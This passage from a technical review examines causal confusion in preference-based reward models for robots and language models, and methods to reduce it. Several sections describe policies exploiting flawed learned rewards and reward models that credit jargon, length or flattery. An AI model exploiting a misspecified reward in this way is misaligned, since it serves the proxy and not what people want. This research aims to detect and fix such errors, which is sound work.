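Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to land gently, gave the opposite result from HalfCheetah. With 52,326 comparisons, the reward model reached 94.3 percent test accuracy, but the policy trained on it had an average true reward of −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward. With less data, the average was below −5,000. In every case, the worse policy had the higher learned reward.

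The true reward combines distance from the landing spot, speed, tilt, leg contact with the ground and engine use. Only one of the nine inputs, the craft's rotation rate, counts as a distractor. Several real objectives therefore seem to cause the confusion here, with almost no contribution from irrelevant features.

The formula suggests another explanation. Apart from engine use, the reward at each step is the change in a score S since the previous step:

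r = S(now) − S(before) − 0.3 × engine use.

The listed inputs don't include the previous state, so the reward model has to estimate the change in S. Speed helps with this, as does the rate of rotation, which determines how the tilt changes. The supposed distractor may therefore carry useful information. The changes in S also work like potential-based shaping, so comparisons of whole trajectories contain little direct evidence about the steps in between. Any of these features could have contributed to the failure.

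### Confusion with a single goal

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built misleading correlations into six small grid-world tasks. In the simplest, an agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In trajectories where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, calm water coincides with success. A reward model that rewards calm water will also reward an agent that stops away from the goal.

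Three of the tasks use the glass of water. In the others, the goal has a particular position or colour in 90 percent of the training environments, but this pattern does not hold in testing.

Across five random seeds, standard preference learning earned an average return of 12.9 (standard deviation 8.2) in the simplest task and 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) in a version with a strip of lava to cross. The best method averaged 18.1 and 17.7, so both tasks were learnable. Chen and colleagues explain that the methods differed mainly in how often a run learned the misleading goal. The same procedure could succeed or fail depending on its random starting point, as with the corridor learner, whose starting weights determined its final ones.

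Causal confusion occurred even in the simplest task, which has a single goal and no trade-off, so it doesn't require preferences that mix objectives. Hwang and colleagues also built a robot test around a single cause, the size of an object, and swapped the objects' colours after training.

Policies can be poor despite an accurate preference model for reasons other than causal confusion. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a model correctly compared about 96 percent of 433 held-out pairs of successful and failed robot trajectories. But training with these preferences led to worse policies than an alternative did, with an average area under the evaluation curve of 19.4 percent against 36.7 percent. The policies' reward came from a separate output of the model, which estimates progress at each moment. The paper explains that accurate comparisons don't ensure that this output is useful.

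### Does the number of objectives matter?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of mixing objectives. Feeding has more objectives than HalfCheetah, but it also has a different robot, more complicated causal features and a patient whose head can get in the way. Tien and colleagues varied distractors, mistakes, network size and available information within a task, but they never removed an objective from the true reward and reran the task. No published robot experiment appears to have done so.

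*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) comes closest. A simulated user compares paths for a self-driving car, and the learner estimates a weight for each of several known features. The basic task uses heading, position in the lane, speed and distance to another car. An extended version adds others, including distance travelled, sideways acceleration and lowest speed. The researchers repeated each experiment 200 times, with ten questions each time.

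A standard method, which chose questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights, learned good paths with four features. In the extended task, it made little progress after the sixth question, and the median path ended up about 5 percent worse than the best one. Wilde and colleagues suspect that the method was approaching a local optimum.

The extended task also has more weights to determine from ten answers, so slower learning doesn't necessarily indicate confusion. A different way of choosing the questions brought the median error close to zero by the eighth question, so the extra features didn't make the task unlearnable. The learner also used a weighted sum of the correct features, so it couldn't give credit to a distractor or miss an objective.

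The paper also shows why errors in the weights are an imperfect measure of harm. In the basic driving task, the researchers tested learned weights in new traffic situations. The quality of the new paths correlated strongly with the quality of the path in the original situation (0.92), but only weakly with the error in the weights (0.28). Quite different weights often led to the same path. An experiment on mixed objectives would therefore have to measure both what the learner gives credit to and how the robot behaves.

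Drago and colleagues prove a result that does depend on having more than one objective. It applies to a learner that also receives the answer "incomparable" when neither trajectory is better on every objective. With two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a loss that is convex in the differences between the trajectories' scores. When a loss is convex, any local minimum is also the best one.

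The problem is roughly that "incomparable" should be likely both when A is faster and B is safer, and when B is faster and A is safer. Halfway between these cases the trajectories are equal, so "indifferent" should be the most likely answer. The loss for "incomparable" may then have to be low at both ends and higher in the middle, which would make it non-convex. This makes fitting harder, but it doesn't show that a learner will confuse the objectives. It also doesn't apply to the robot experiments, where the labels never included "incomparable".

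A simulation in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) varies the number of dimensions and the correlation between options while keeping the rest of the problem the same. It uses a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and there are no states. It measures cumulative regret, the total loss compared with always choosing the best option.

With two dimensions, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.8 increased a standard method's regret from 58.2 to 61.4. With five dimensions and a correlation of 0.8, its regret was 64.2. Under the same three conditions, the paper's proposed method had regrets of 32.7, 34.0 and 34.8, with reported margins of about 2 to 3. The effect was therefore small for the standard method and hard to distinguish from chance for the proposed one. The dimensions are also components of a hidden vector that determines the rewards,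 not objectives that a person weighs against one another. Regret also doesn't show which dimensions a method credited incorrectly.

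## Does the same confusion appear in reward models for language models?

The robot experiments never varied the correlation between two objectives while holding everything else fixed. This is easier to do with language models, because some public data sets score each reply on several objectives separately. One such experiment suggests that reward models for text can give the wrong weights to two real objectives when the two are correlated in the training data. The evidence that these models rely on surface features such as jargon is more direct.

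### One label for a whole reply

For language models, a reply takes the place of a trajectory. Each comparison contains a prompt, the reply a person preferred and the reply they rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual reward model as a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, typically at the end of the reply. Scoring the whole reply at once avoids the problem of adding up step rewards.

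The preference label still mixes helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness with length and style. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two replies. All seven found reply A warmer and reply B more direct, and six found A more persuasive. But three preferred A overall and four preferred B, presumably because they weighed these qualities differently. Reply A also broke off early in the source data, which may have decided some votes. The overall labels don't record the judgments on each quality or the reasons for the final choice.

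### A preference as the outcome of a treatment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference learning in the terms used for drug trials. The treatment is a prompt with two replies, and the outcome is the person's choice between them. Each person would make a choice for every treatment, but the data contain only a few of those choices. A reward model has to predict the rest.

Three assumptions make this possible. The recorded answer must be the one the person would give to that prompt and those replies (consistency). The choice of texts shown to a person must be unrelated to how that person would answer (unconfoundedness). Every combination of prompt and replies must have some chance of appearing (positivity). Under these assumptions and the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the observed odds equals the true difference in reward between the two replies.

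Positivity can't realistically hold for raw text, because almost every possible reply is missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features, assuming that these capture everything that affects the reward. Some features belong to the prompt, such as the type of task, and others to the reply, such as its conciseness. A fixed bonus for a type of prompt would cancel out when two replies are compared, because both answer the same prompt. But the prompt can change how much a feature of the reply matters. For example, people may want a summary to be more concise than a story.

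They add that these assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For instance, a learner with data from several environments may be able to assume less.

### When truthfulness and instruction-following go together

Their first experiment uses UltraFeedback, in which a language model had scored each reply from 0 to 5 on several objectives. The researchers defined the true reward as

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

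and labelled the reply with the higher r as preferred, choosing at random in a tie. The reward model received the texts and labels but not the scores. It was a small network on top of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. In this case they came from Llama 3 8B, which the researchers did not train further.

They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. The sets differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two replies correlated with the gap in instruction-following. The researchers then tested each reward model on new comparisons of the same kind and on conflicting ones, where one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. These are the averages over three runs:

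| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A conflicting pair tests the relative weights of the objectives, like the choice between X and Y in the corridor. If the score gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the proportion of conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. This proportion falls from 50 percent at ρ = 0 to about 14 percent at ρ = 0.9, which gives the model far fewer chances to learn the weights.

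The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the value in the third row, so a developer who trained on the full dataset would face much the same difficulty.

Conflicting pairs were harder even after training without correlation, perhaps because the objectives partly cancel out and leave a smaller difference in reward. The fall from 64.5 to 57.8 percent is therefore a better measure of the harm than the gap between the two columns.

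Both objectives affect the true reward, so this experiment comes closest to showing a model attribute one real objective's effect to another. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured accuracy, not the weight the model gave to each objective. Apart from ties, the labels followed the formula exactly, so an accuracy below 70 percent also suggests that the network often failed to recover the scores from the text. With fewer conflicting pairs, the network may have become worse at recognising each objective rather than at weighing them.

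### When people's aims shape their prompts

Unconfoundedness can fail when people write the prompts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive replies full of jargon and tend to like them. Most of the data on jargon then come from people who like it, and a reward model may wrongly predict that everyone does. Correcting for this requires data on who is judging the replies, or what that person wants.

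The second experiment tests this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. The prompts differ between the two criteria because annotators testing harmlessness tried to provoke harmful replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels for the criterion that each annotator did not use. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the criterion matched the kind of prompt, from 50 to 100 percent of the 30,000 training comparisons.

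They compared three reward models, all of which received the criterion. The simplest took it as an extra input. Another shared its first layers between the criteria but had a separate output for each. The adversarial model added a second network that tried to guess the criterion from the shared layers, while training adjusted those layers to make the guess fail. This was meant to remove information about the kind of prompt, for which the criterion served as a stand-in. The table gives their accuracy on mismatched comparisons, such as helpfulness judgments on prompts written to provoke harm:

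| Matching comparisons in training | Criterion as input | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

On matching comparisons, all three models improved over the same range. The adversarial model, for example, rose from 66.3 to 68.4 percent. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen results improve and missed the worsening problem.

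The adversarial method helped most when the training data contained some mismatched comparisons, and didn't help when it contained none. At 80 percent matching, it added 2.7 points to the accuracy of separate outputs. At 50 percent, where the criterion and the kind of prompt were unrelated, it still added 0.8 points, so part of its benefit may have another cause.

In this experiment, the type of prompt acts as a distractor. A model might learn what a harmless reply to a dangerous request looks like, then misjudge harmlessness in an ordinary conversation. Each label concerned only one criterion, so the model could not credit one objective for a preference that came from another. The models also had access to stated aims, which developers often lack because real users rarely provide them.

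### Does length deserve its credit?

Both experiments relied on artificial labels. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) instead analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to replies from 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. They estimated how the ratings varied with twelve features of the text, comparing only replies to the same prompt and controlling for which model wrote each reply.

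Length had the strongest association with the score. Replies one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with scores 2.14 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference.

This doesn't prove that length is a distractor. The median reply had only 57 words, so a longer one may well have said more. Participants also rated longer replies as more factual. The researchers tried to measure factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, but these counts barely correlated with how factual participants found the replies. The effect they attribute to length may therefore come from factual content, much as the effect the corridor learner attributed to clearance came from progress, which it could not observe.

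Length itself seems to matter to some people. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied the ratings themselves, so neither finding shows what a reward model would learn.

The association with length also depends on the data set. In MultiPref, another collection of human judgments, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that annotators preferred replies at least one and a half times as long as the alternative by odds of 2.7 to 1. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that preferred replies in HH-RLHF averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The preference for politeness also varies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that annotators in general chatbot-arena data, unlike those in MultiPref and PRISM (the source of the 29,347 ratings), did not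 appear to prefer polite replies.

Oprea and Bâra also gave reward models four explicit measurements of each HH-RLHF reply: its length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The best text-only model scored 0.74, and all four measurements together raised this to 0.84. The paper attributes the gain to interactions between features that are weak on their own.

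Adding the measurements one at a time raised the score by 0.03 for length, 0.06 for toxicity, 0.02 for refusal and 0.05 for similarity. These gains sum to 0.16, more than the joint gain of 0.10, so the measurements seem to overlap. The experiment shows that the measurements help to predict preferences, but it doesn't show that a text-only model relied on length or confused two objectives.

### Changing one feature at a time

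A more direct test is to change one feature of a reply and see whether its reward changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result into a plainer version for comparison, so both versions had been through the same kind of rewriting. The study used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair of replies.

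The researchers tested four reward models and three language models used as judges. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50 percent of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for lists. The reward models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, so that preference alone is not evidence of confusion.

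The reward models may have learned to prefer jargon from a slight imbalance in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one reply contained jargon, annotators preferred that reply 54.4 percent of the time. The jargon in those replies may have accompanied expertise. When the rewriting added jargon without expertise, the reward models often still rewarded it.

This is good evidence of reliance on a distractor, although a rewrite can also change things the researchers did not intend to change. The evidence on vagueness is less clear, because the vague replies made many general claims and the others made a few specific ones. The models may have been rewarding breadth, which people also value, at the expense of precision. The researchers would have had to vary breadth and precision separately to find out.

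### One reward and a hundred directions

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for several objectives in ordinary overall preferences. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most. Each direction can serve as a reward, so the researchers call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

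They compared the first 100 directions with a single reward fitted to the same preferences. With embeddings from a reward model based on Gemma 2B, the single reward was right on 69.0 percent of comparisons about humour, while the best direction was right on 96.4 percent. For user-friendliness, the figures were 50.6 and 79.8 percent.

The researchers picked the best direction by its test score, which inflates these figures. If 100 independent directions performed at chance on 80 comparisons, the best would typically get about 64 percent right. Luck alone therefore cannot explain the result for humour, but it may have contributed.

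In a fairer test, Luo and colleagues used five labelled examples of each quality to decide how much weight to give each direction. Average accuracy on five qualities was 90.0 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for the single reward. But the same procedure with random directions reached 84.8 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on finding special directions. With a larger model, Llama 3 8B, random directions did slightly worse than the single reward, but the decomposed rewards still did better.

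The embeddings evidently contain information about humour that the single reward does not fully use. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may care little about humour when they judge a reply overall. The results show that an overall reward can be a poor measure of one quality, but not that it attributed one objective's effect to another.

### What does not carry over from robots

The language model data differ from the robot data in ways that could make confusion more or less likely. In the robot trajectories, random actions probably made several objectives worse at once. Replies from language models are mostly fluent, and a correlation that holds for one kind of prompt may fail for another. Many people also label the replies, whereas each simulated robot task had one fixed reward.

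Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, while the robot networks had to learn useful features from the comparisons. Pretraining may help a reward model detect humour or truthfulness, but it can also make jargon easy to detect. It does not determine how much each should count towards the reward.

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Write x for the prompt, y for the reply, π₀ for the starting policy and π for the new one. Training then maximises the average of

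r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a reply 0.5 extra points for jargon. With β = 1, the odds of that reply against an otherwise equal plain one rise by a factor of 1.65. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 148. The penalty limits the effect of misplaced credit, but a weak one still lets a small error change the policy drastically.

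A language model can calculate the probability of its own replies, so this penalty doesn't need a separate classifier like the one that Tien and colleagues' robot policies may have exploited.

Neither Kobalczyk and van der Schaar nor Luo and colleagues trained a policy on their rewards, so their experiments cannot show reward misidentification. The reward models in the UltraFeedback experiment were also much less accurate than those in the main robot tasks, never reaching 70 percent accuracy even on familiar kinds of comparison.

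## Do better-chosen comparisons or stated reasons remove the confusion?

A learner can infer how to weigh two objectives from comparisons in which the two conflict, but such comparisons are scarce when the objectives usually rise together. A designer can look for these comparisons or ask people for the reasons behind their choices. Researchers have tried both remedies, mostly on simulated robots.

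### Pairs on which the candidate rewards disagree

Several sets of weights fitted the corridor comparisons in which progress and clearance rose together. Suppose the designer adds a pair in which trajectory A scores 2 higher than trajectory B on progress and 1 lower on clearance.

| Weights (progress, clearance) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the person's own | 0 | 50% |
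| (3, 0) | 6 | 99.8% |
| (0, 3) | −3 | 4.7% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 82% |

The four predictions differ, so this pair can separate rewards that the earlier data could not. But the person is indifferent between A and B, so they are equally likely to choose either. Choosing B would count heavily against (3, 0), and choosing A would count against (0, 3). Finer distinctions take many more answers. It typically takes about 12 answers to favour the true weights over (1.5, 1.5) by 20 to 1, and about 270 to favour them as strongly over (0.9, 2.1).

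Letting the person answer "equal" would help. If the program counts a tie as half a vote for each trajectory, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, which means 2w_p = w_c. One tie then gives the right ratio, although people also call trajectories equal when they differ slightly.

Wrong answers on close pairs can badly damage a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models for text after reversing 30 percent of the labels. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those of the clearest pairs left it largely intact. An indifferent person answers at random, which does less harm than always answering wrongly, but a designer who asks mostly about close pairs still depends on careful answers.

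Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that earlier methods looked for questions whose answers the robot could not predict, without considering how easily the person could answer. Two identical trajectories show why this matters. The robot cannot predict the choice, but the choice contains no information about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. It can be written as

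gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer with probability q. The average is over the rewards that the learner still considers possible.

If the learner considers the four sets of weights in the table equally likely, the indifferent pair has an information gain of 0.48 bits. The original pair, X and Y, has a gain of 0.64 bits and is easier for the person, who chooses Y 95 percent of the time. A pair with equal differences in progress and clearance has no gain, because all four sets of weights predict the same answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations and user study, choosing questions by information gain made them easier to answer and sped up learning.

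### A benchmark with misleading trajectories

Bıyık and colleagues' criterion assumes a reasonable set of candidate rewards. Chen and colleagues tested it with neural networks on their six grid-world tasks, in which calm water, position or colour can mislead the reward model. They limited low-return trajectories to 10 percent of the data because real failures are costly to record. This limit also left the learner with few examples of an agent stopping in the wrong place.

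Their own method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It uses information gain to choose a new trajectory, which the person compares with others in the list until its rank is known. The program then infers other comparisons from the ranking, so if A beats B and B beats C, it records that A beats C without asking.

Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with choosing pairs at random, by information gain, and by volume removal, which picks pairs whose answers rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Every method was limited to 300 answers in four tasks and 600 in Lava-Position and Go to Door. The table gives average returns over five runs. The last column gives the probability of IMPEC showing at least this large an advantage over random pairs if it were no better than them.

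| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value for IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

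IMPEC had the highest average in five tasks, but the evidence is strong only in Lava-Position. Choosing pairs by information gain alone gave a lower average than random pairs in four tasks and no clear improvement in the other two.

A larger test used 25 runs per method and counted a run as failed if its average return was 10 or less. Six runs failed with random pairs, six with information gain but no ranked list, and two with IMPEC. Four IMPEC runs failed when it picked trajectories at random, and three failed when it did not fill in the implied comparisons. These differences are too small to show which part of IMPEC matters most.

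The implied comparisons can't separate objectives in a linear reward. The difference in scores between A and C is the sum of two differences that the person has already judged:

f(A) − f(C) = (f(A) − f(B)) + (f(B) − f(C)).

If a change to the weights affects neither of the original predictions, it doesn't affect the implied one either. The extra examples may still help a neural network fit the ranking, but one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong half of a 30-item list and create a dozen false comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the error rate low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

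More random comparisons also reduced the confusion. Some runs still failed with 900, but with 1,500 the results varied about as little as IMPEC's did with its budget of 300 answers. The random comparisons must therefore have contained some evidence against the misleading features, but IMPEC needed fewer answers to use it.

### Creating the comparisons that are missing

Stored trajectories don't help if, as in the detour example, the robot never tried the behaviour that the person would have preferred. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates new trajectories from rewards that are still possible under the learner's current estimate. It samples many sets of weights, keeps a few that differ widely, and computes the best trajectory under each set. It then shows the person the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. For the detours, the weights (3, 0) produce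 width 0 and the weights (0, 3) produce width 4. Comparing these two detours could have exposed the error.

The program also changes the environment. If the shortest route always crosses asphalt, for example, the person's choices may not show whether they care about distance or asphalt. Putting a different surface on that route separates the two. CRED searches for the change that allows the most informative comparison.

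Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They scored each learned reward by its correlation with the true reward over a grid of feature values. The grid includes combinations that may not occur in the trajectories, so it can reveal weights that fit only because two features were correlated. CRED's final correlations were 0.998 in a version of Lunar Lander, 0.979 for a robot carrying coffee across a table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing between terrains. The correlation levelled off at around 0.6 for a method that mostly followed the current best estimate of the reward.

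Removing either the generated trajectories or the designed environments from CRED slowed learning or lowered the final score. In the delivery task, CRED did not outperform random trajectories in random environments. Some of those random trajectories never reached the goal, which made them varied but also harder for people to judge.

In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task and method. The median correlation for the coffee robot was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories and environments, and 0.51 with the method that followed the current estimate. For the delivery robot, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's advantage was statistically significant except against the random method in the coffee task. Participants had instructions on what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt while bearing in mind that grass uses more energy. The experiment therefore tested whether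 the questions could recover a known trade-off.

This is good evidence that well-designed comparisons can separate several real objectives. But CRED starts with a list of the correct features and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them, so it cannot recover an objective missing from the list. Tung and colleagues also did not add distractors to test whether the learner would give them weight.

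### Asking which features mattered

Another approach is to ask people more about an ordinary pair instead of designing a revealing one. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which option they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and which features had mattered. Training minimises a weighted sum of two Bradley-Terry losses, one for the overall comparisons and one for the feature comparisons.

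The program treats any feature the person does not mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then makes copies of the comparison, swapping the two options' values on the unmentioned features and keeping the answer the same.

Suppose the person in the corridor prefers Y to X and mentions only clearance. The program copies the comparison and swaps the progress scores in the copy, so Y scores 4 on progress and X scores 1. Y is now 3 ahead on progress in the copy, after being 3 behind in the original. If the weights start at zero, the two comparisons' effects on the progress weight cancel. The learner no longer gives progress a negative weight, as it did from the original pair alone, but its weight on progress stays at 0, when the person's own weight is 1.

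Swapping can also produce a false answer when a person leaves out some reasons. Suppose the preferred trajectory is better by 3 points on progress, 2 on clearance and 2 on comfort, and the person mentions only progress. If the program swaps the clearance and comfort values between the two trajectories, the preferred trajectory becomes 1 point worse overall, but the program still records it as preferred.

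Peng and colleagues tested the method on choices between mushrooms with six features. They used rewards that depended on one, three or all six features, and scored the learned reward by the probability it gave to the best mushroom. With simulated answers, the combined method needed fewer comparisons than learning from overall preferences alone, especially when only one feature mattered. It also learned faster in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

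They then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The combined method again learned faster. Participants who gave both descriptions and feature comparisons did not take significantly longer than those who gave only overall preferences. Those who gave feature comparisons without descriptions did take longer, which is odd because they had less to do. With only 12 people per group, this result may be due to chance.

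The participants worked from a reward function the researchers gave them, so they knew which features mattered. The pairs were also random, without a misleading correlation that later disappeared. The experiments show that feature questions reduce the number of comparisons needed, but they don't directly test causal confusion.

### From written reasons to highlighted moments

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain their choices in their own words. Their program processes each explanation as follows:

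1. GPT-4 receives the text, a description of the task and a list of features. For each feature that the person mentioned, it outputs whether the robot behaved well or badly and whether the feature's value was high or low.
2. The program calculates that feature at every step of the preferred segment. It finds the short stretch where the value is highest or lowest, depending on the output, and marks it as a positive or negative highlight.
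3. Training adds two terms to the usual preference loss, one to raise the reward in positive highlights and one to lower it in negative highlights.

In one example, a person wrote that the robot had come less close to hitting "a human/wall" and moved more slowly. GPT-4 listed a high distance from humans and a low speed, both as positive. The wall was not on the list of features and does not appear in the output.

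The stated aim of the two extra terms corresponds to minimising

preference loss − α₊ × (reward in positive highlights) + α₋ × (reward in negative highlights),

with positive α₊ and α₋. Within each highlight, later steps count more than earlier ones. The equations in *PREDILECT* give the two terms the opposite signs, which would work against the stated aim if training minimised them with positive weights.

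A highlight marks when something good happened, but the reward model still has to infer what it was. If the corridor robot was in a patch of sunlight when it was furthest from people, raising the reward there could credit the sunlight as well as the distance. Other highlights would have to break that correlation.

Holk and colleagues first tested the method on Reacher and a simulated running robot called Cheetah. A program provided both the reasons and the preferences, 10 percent of which were wrong. The robots learned faster from 200 comparisons with reasons than from 400 without. On Cheetah, the final return was 2,378 with the full method. With only the highlight terms, it was 635 after 200 comparisons and 968 after 400, so the preferences were still important.

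The simulated reasons were unusually helpful because they gave the learner a strong hint about the true reward. They always concerned its main term, which was speed on Cheetah and distance to the target on Reacher.

In the user study, a robot moved among three people to reach a star. Each of two 20-person groups gave 400 preferences, and one group could also explain its choices, which it did for 61 percent of them. The policy trained with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained without them. When Holk and colleagues used only the safety-related reasons, the robot maintained a stronger tendency to avoid people during training.

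GPT-4 agreed with a human reader 86 percent of the time on which feature the person meant, 77 percent on whether the behaviour was good or bad, and 80 percent on whether the value was high or low. About 12 percent of the features it reported were ones the person had not mentioned. It most often misread comments about speed. Holk and colleagues suggest this is because moving fast helps the robot reach its goal, while moving slowly makes people feel safe. The explanations were supposed to clarify this kind of conflict.

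They attribute the improvement to less causal confusion, but they measured returns and behaviour, not which features the reward model relied on. They also did not change a misleading correlation after training. The extra information may instead have helped the robot learn from fewer comparisons.

### Using a reason as a direction

Hwang and colleagues tested that kind of change directly in work presented at ICLR in 2026. Their method, ReCouPLe, needs no list of features. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into an embedding θ and the reason into an embedding ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into an embedding φ of the same length, and the trajectory's reward is

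r = φ·θ.

ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. The reason loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss computed from r∥ alone, so the model can reduce it only by fitting the choice with the part of the reward that lies along the stated reason.

The two variants of ReCouPLe differ in how they treat r⊥, the part of the reward outside the stated reason. ReCouPLe-EC adds (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))² to the loss, which pushes the two trajectories towards equal r⊥. ReCouPLe-IC allows r⊥ to differ but encourages the preferred trajectory's lead in r∥ to exceed its lead in r⊥, and it also includes the ordinary preference loss. Both variants have a further term that keeps r∥ from making up the whole reward.

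Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). The first number in φ is then r∥ and the second is r⊥. If the rejected trajectory is at (0, 0), the usual loss is the same whether the preferred trajectory is at (3, 0) or (0, 3), but the reason loss is low only for (3, 0).

This doesn't ensure that the first number measures what the person meant. If the larger cube is always red, the network could use that number to represent redness and reduce the loss just as well. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and blue when it had to place or push it. The stated reason was always that the cube was larger, so the shared direction could consistently represent size but not colour.

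### The colour-swap test

Hwang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 comparisons per task, then swapped the colours. The baselines used preferences from one task, preferences from several tasks, or an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method that gave each trajectory an extra score for the stated reason. Nearly all the accuracies were above 90 percent before the swap. The table gives the results after the swap, averaged over three runs, for models that received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers.

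| Method | Pick, 2 tasks | Place, 2 tasks | Pick, 4 tasks | Push, 4 tasks | Place, 4 tasks | Pull, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% | 98.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Preferences, several tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 70.7% | 100% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Extra score for the reason | 62.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 82.0% | 94.0% | 77.3% | 100% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
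| ReCouPLe-IC | 63.3% | 80.7% | 60.0% | 100% | 80.7% | 86.7% |

ReCouPLe-EC improved Pick and Place but did slightly worse on Pull, while ReCouPLe-IC brought little benefit. The confusion was stronger when the models received camera images:

| Method | Pick, 2 tasks | Push, 2 tasks | Pick, 4 tasks | Push, 4 tasks | Place, 4 tasks | Pull, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task | 16.7% | 61.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
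| Preferences, several tasks | 16.7% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Extra score for the reason | 29.0% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 70.7% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 43.3% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

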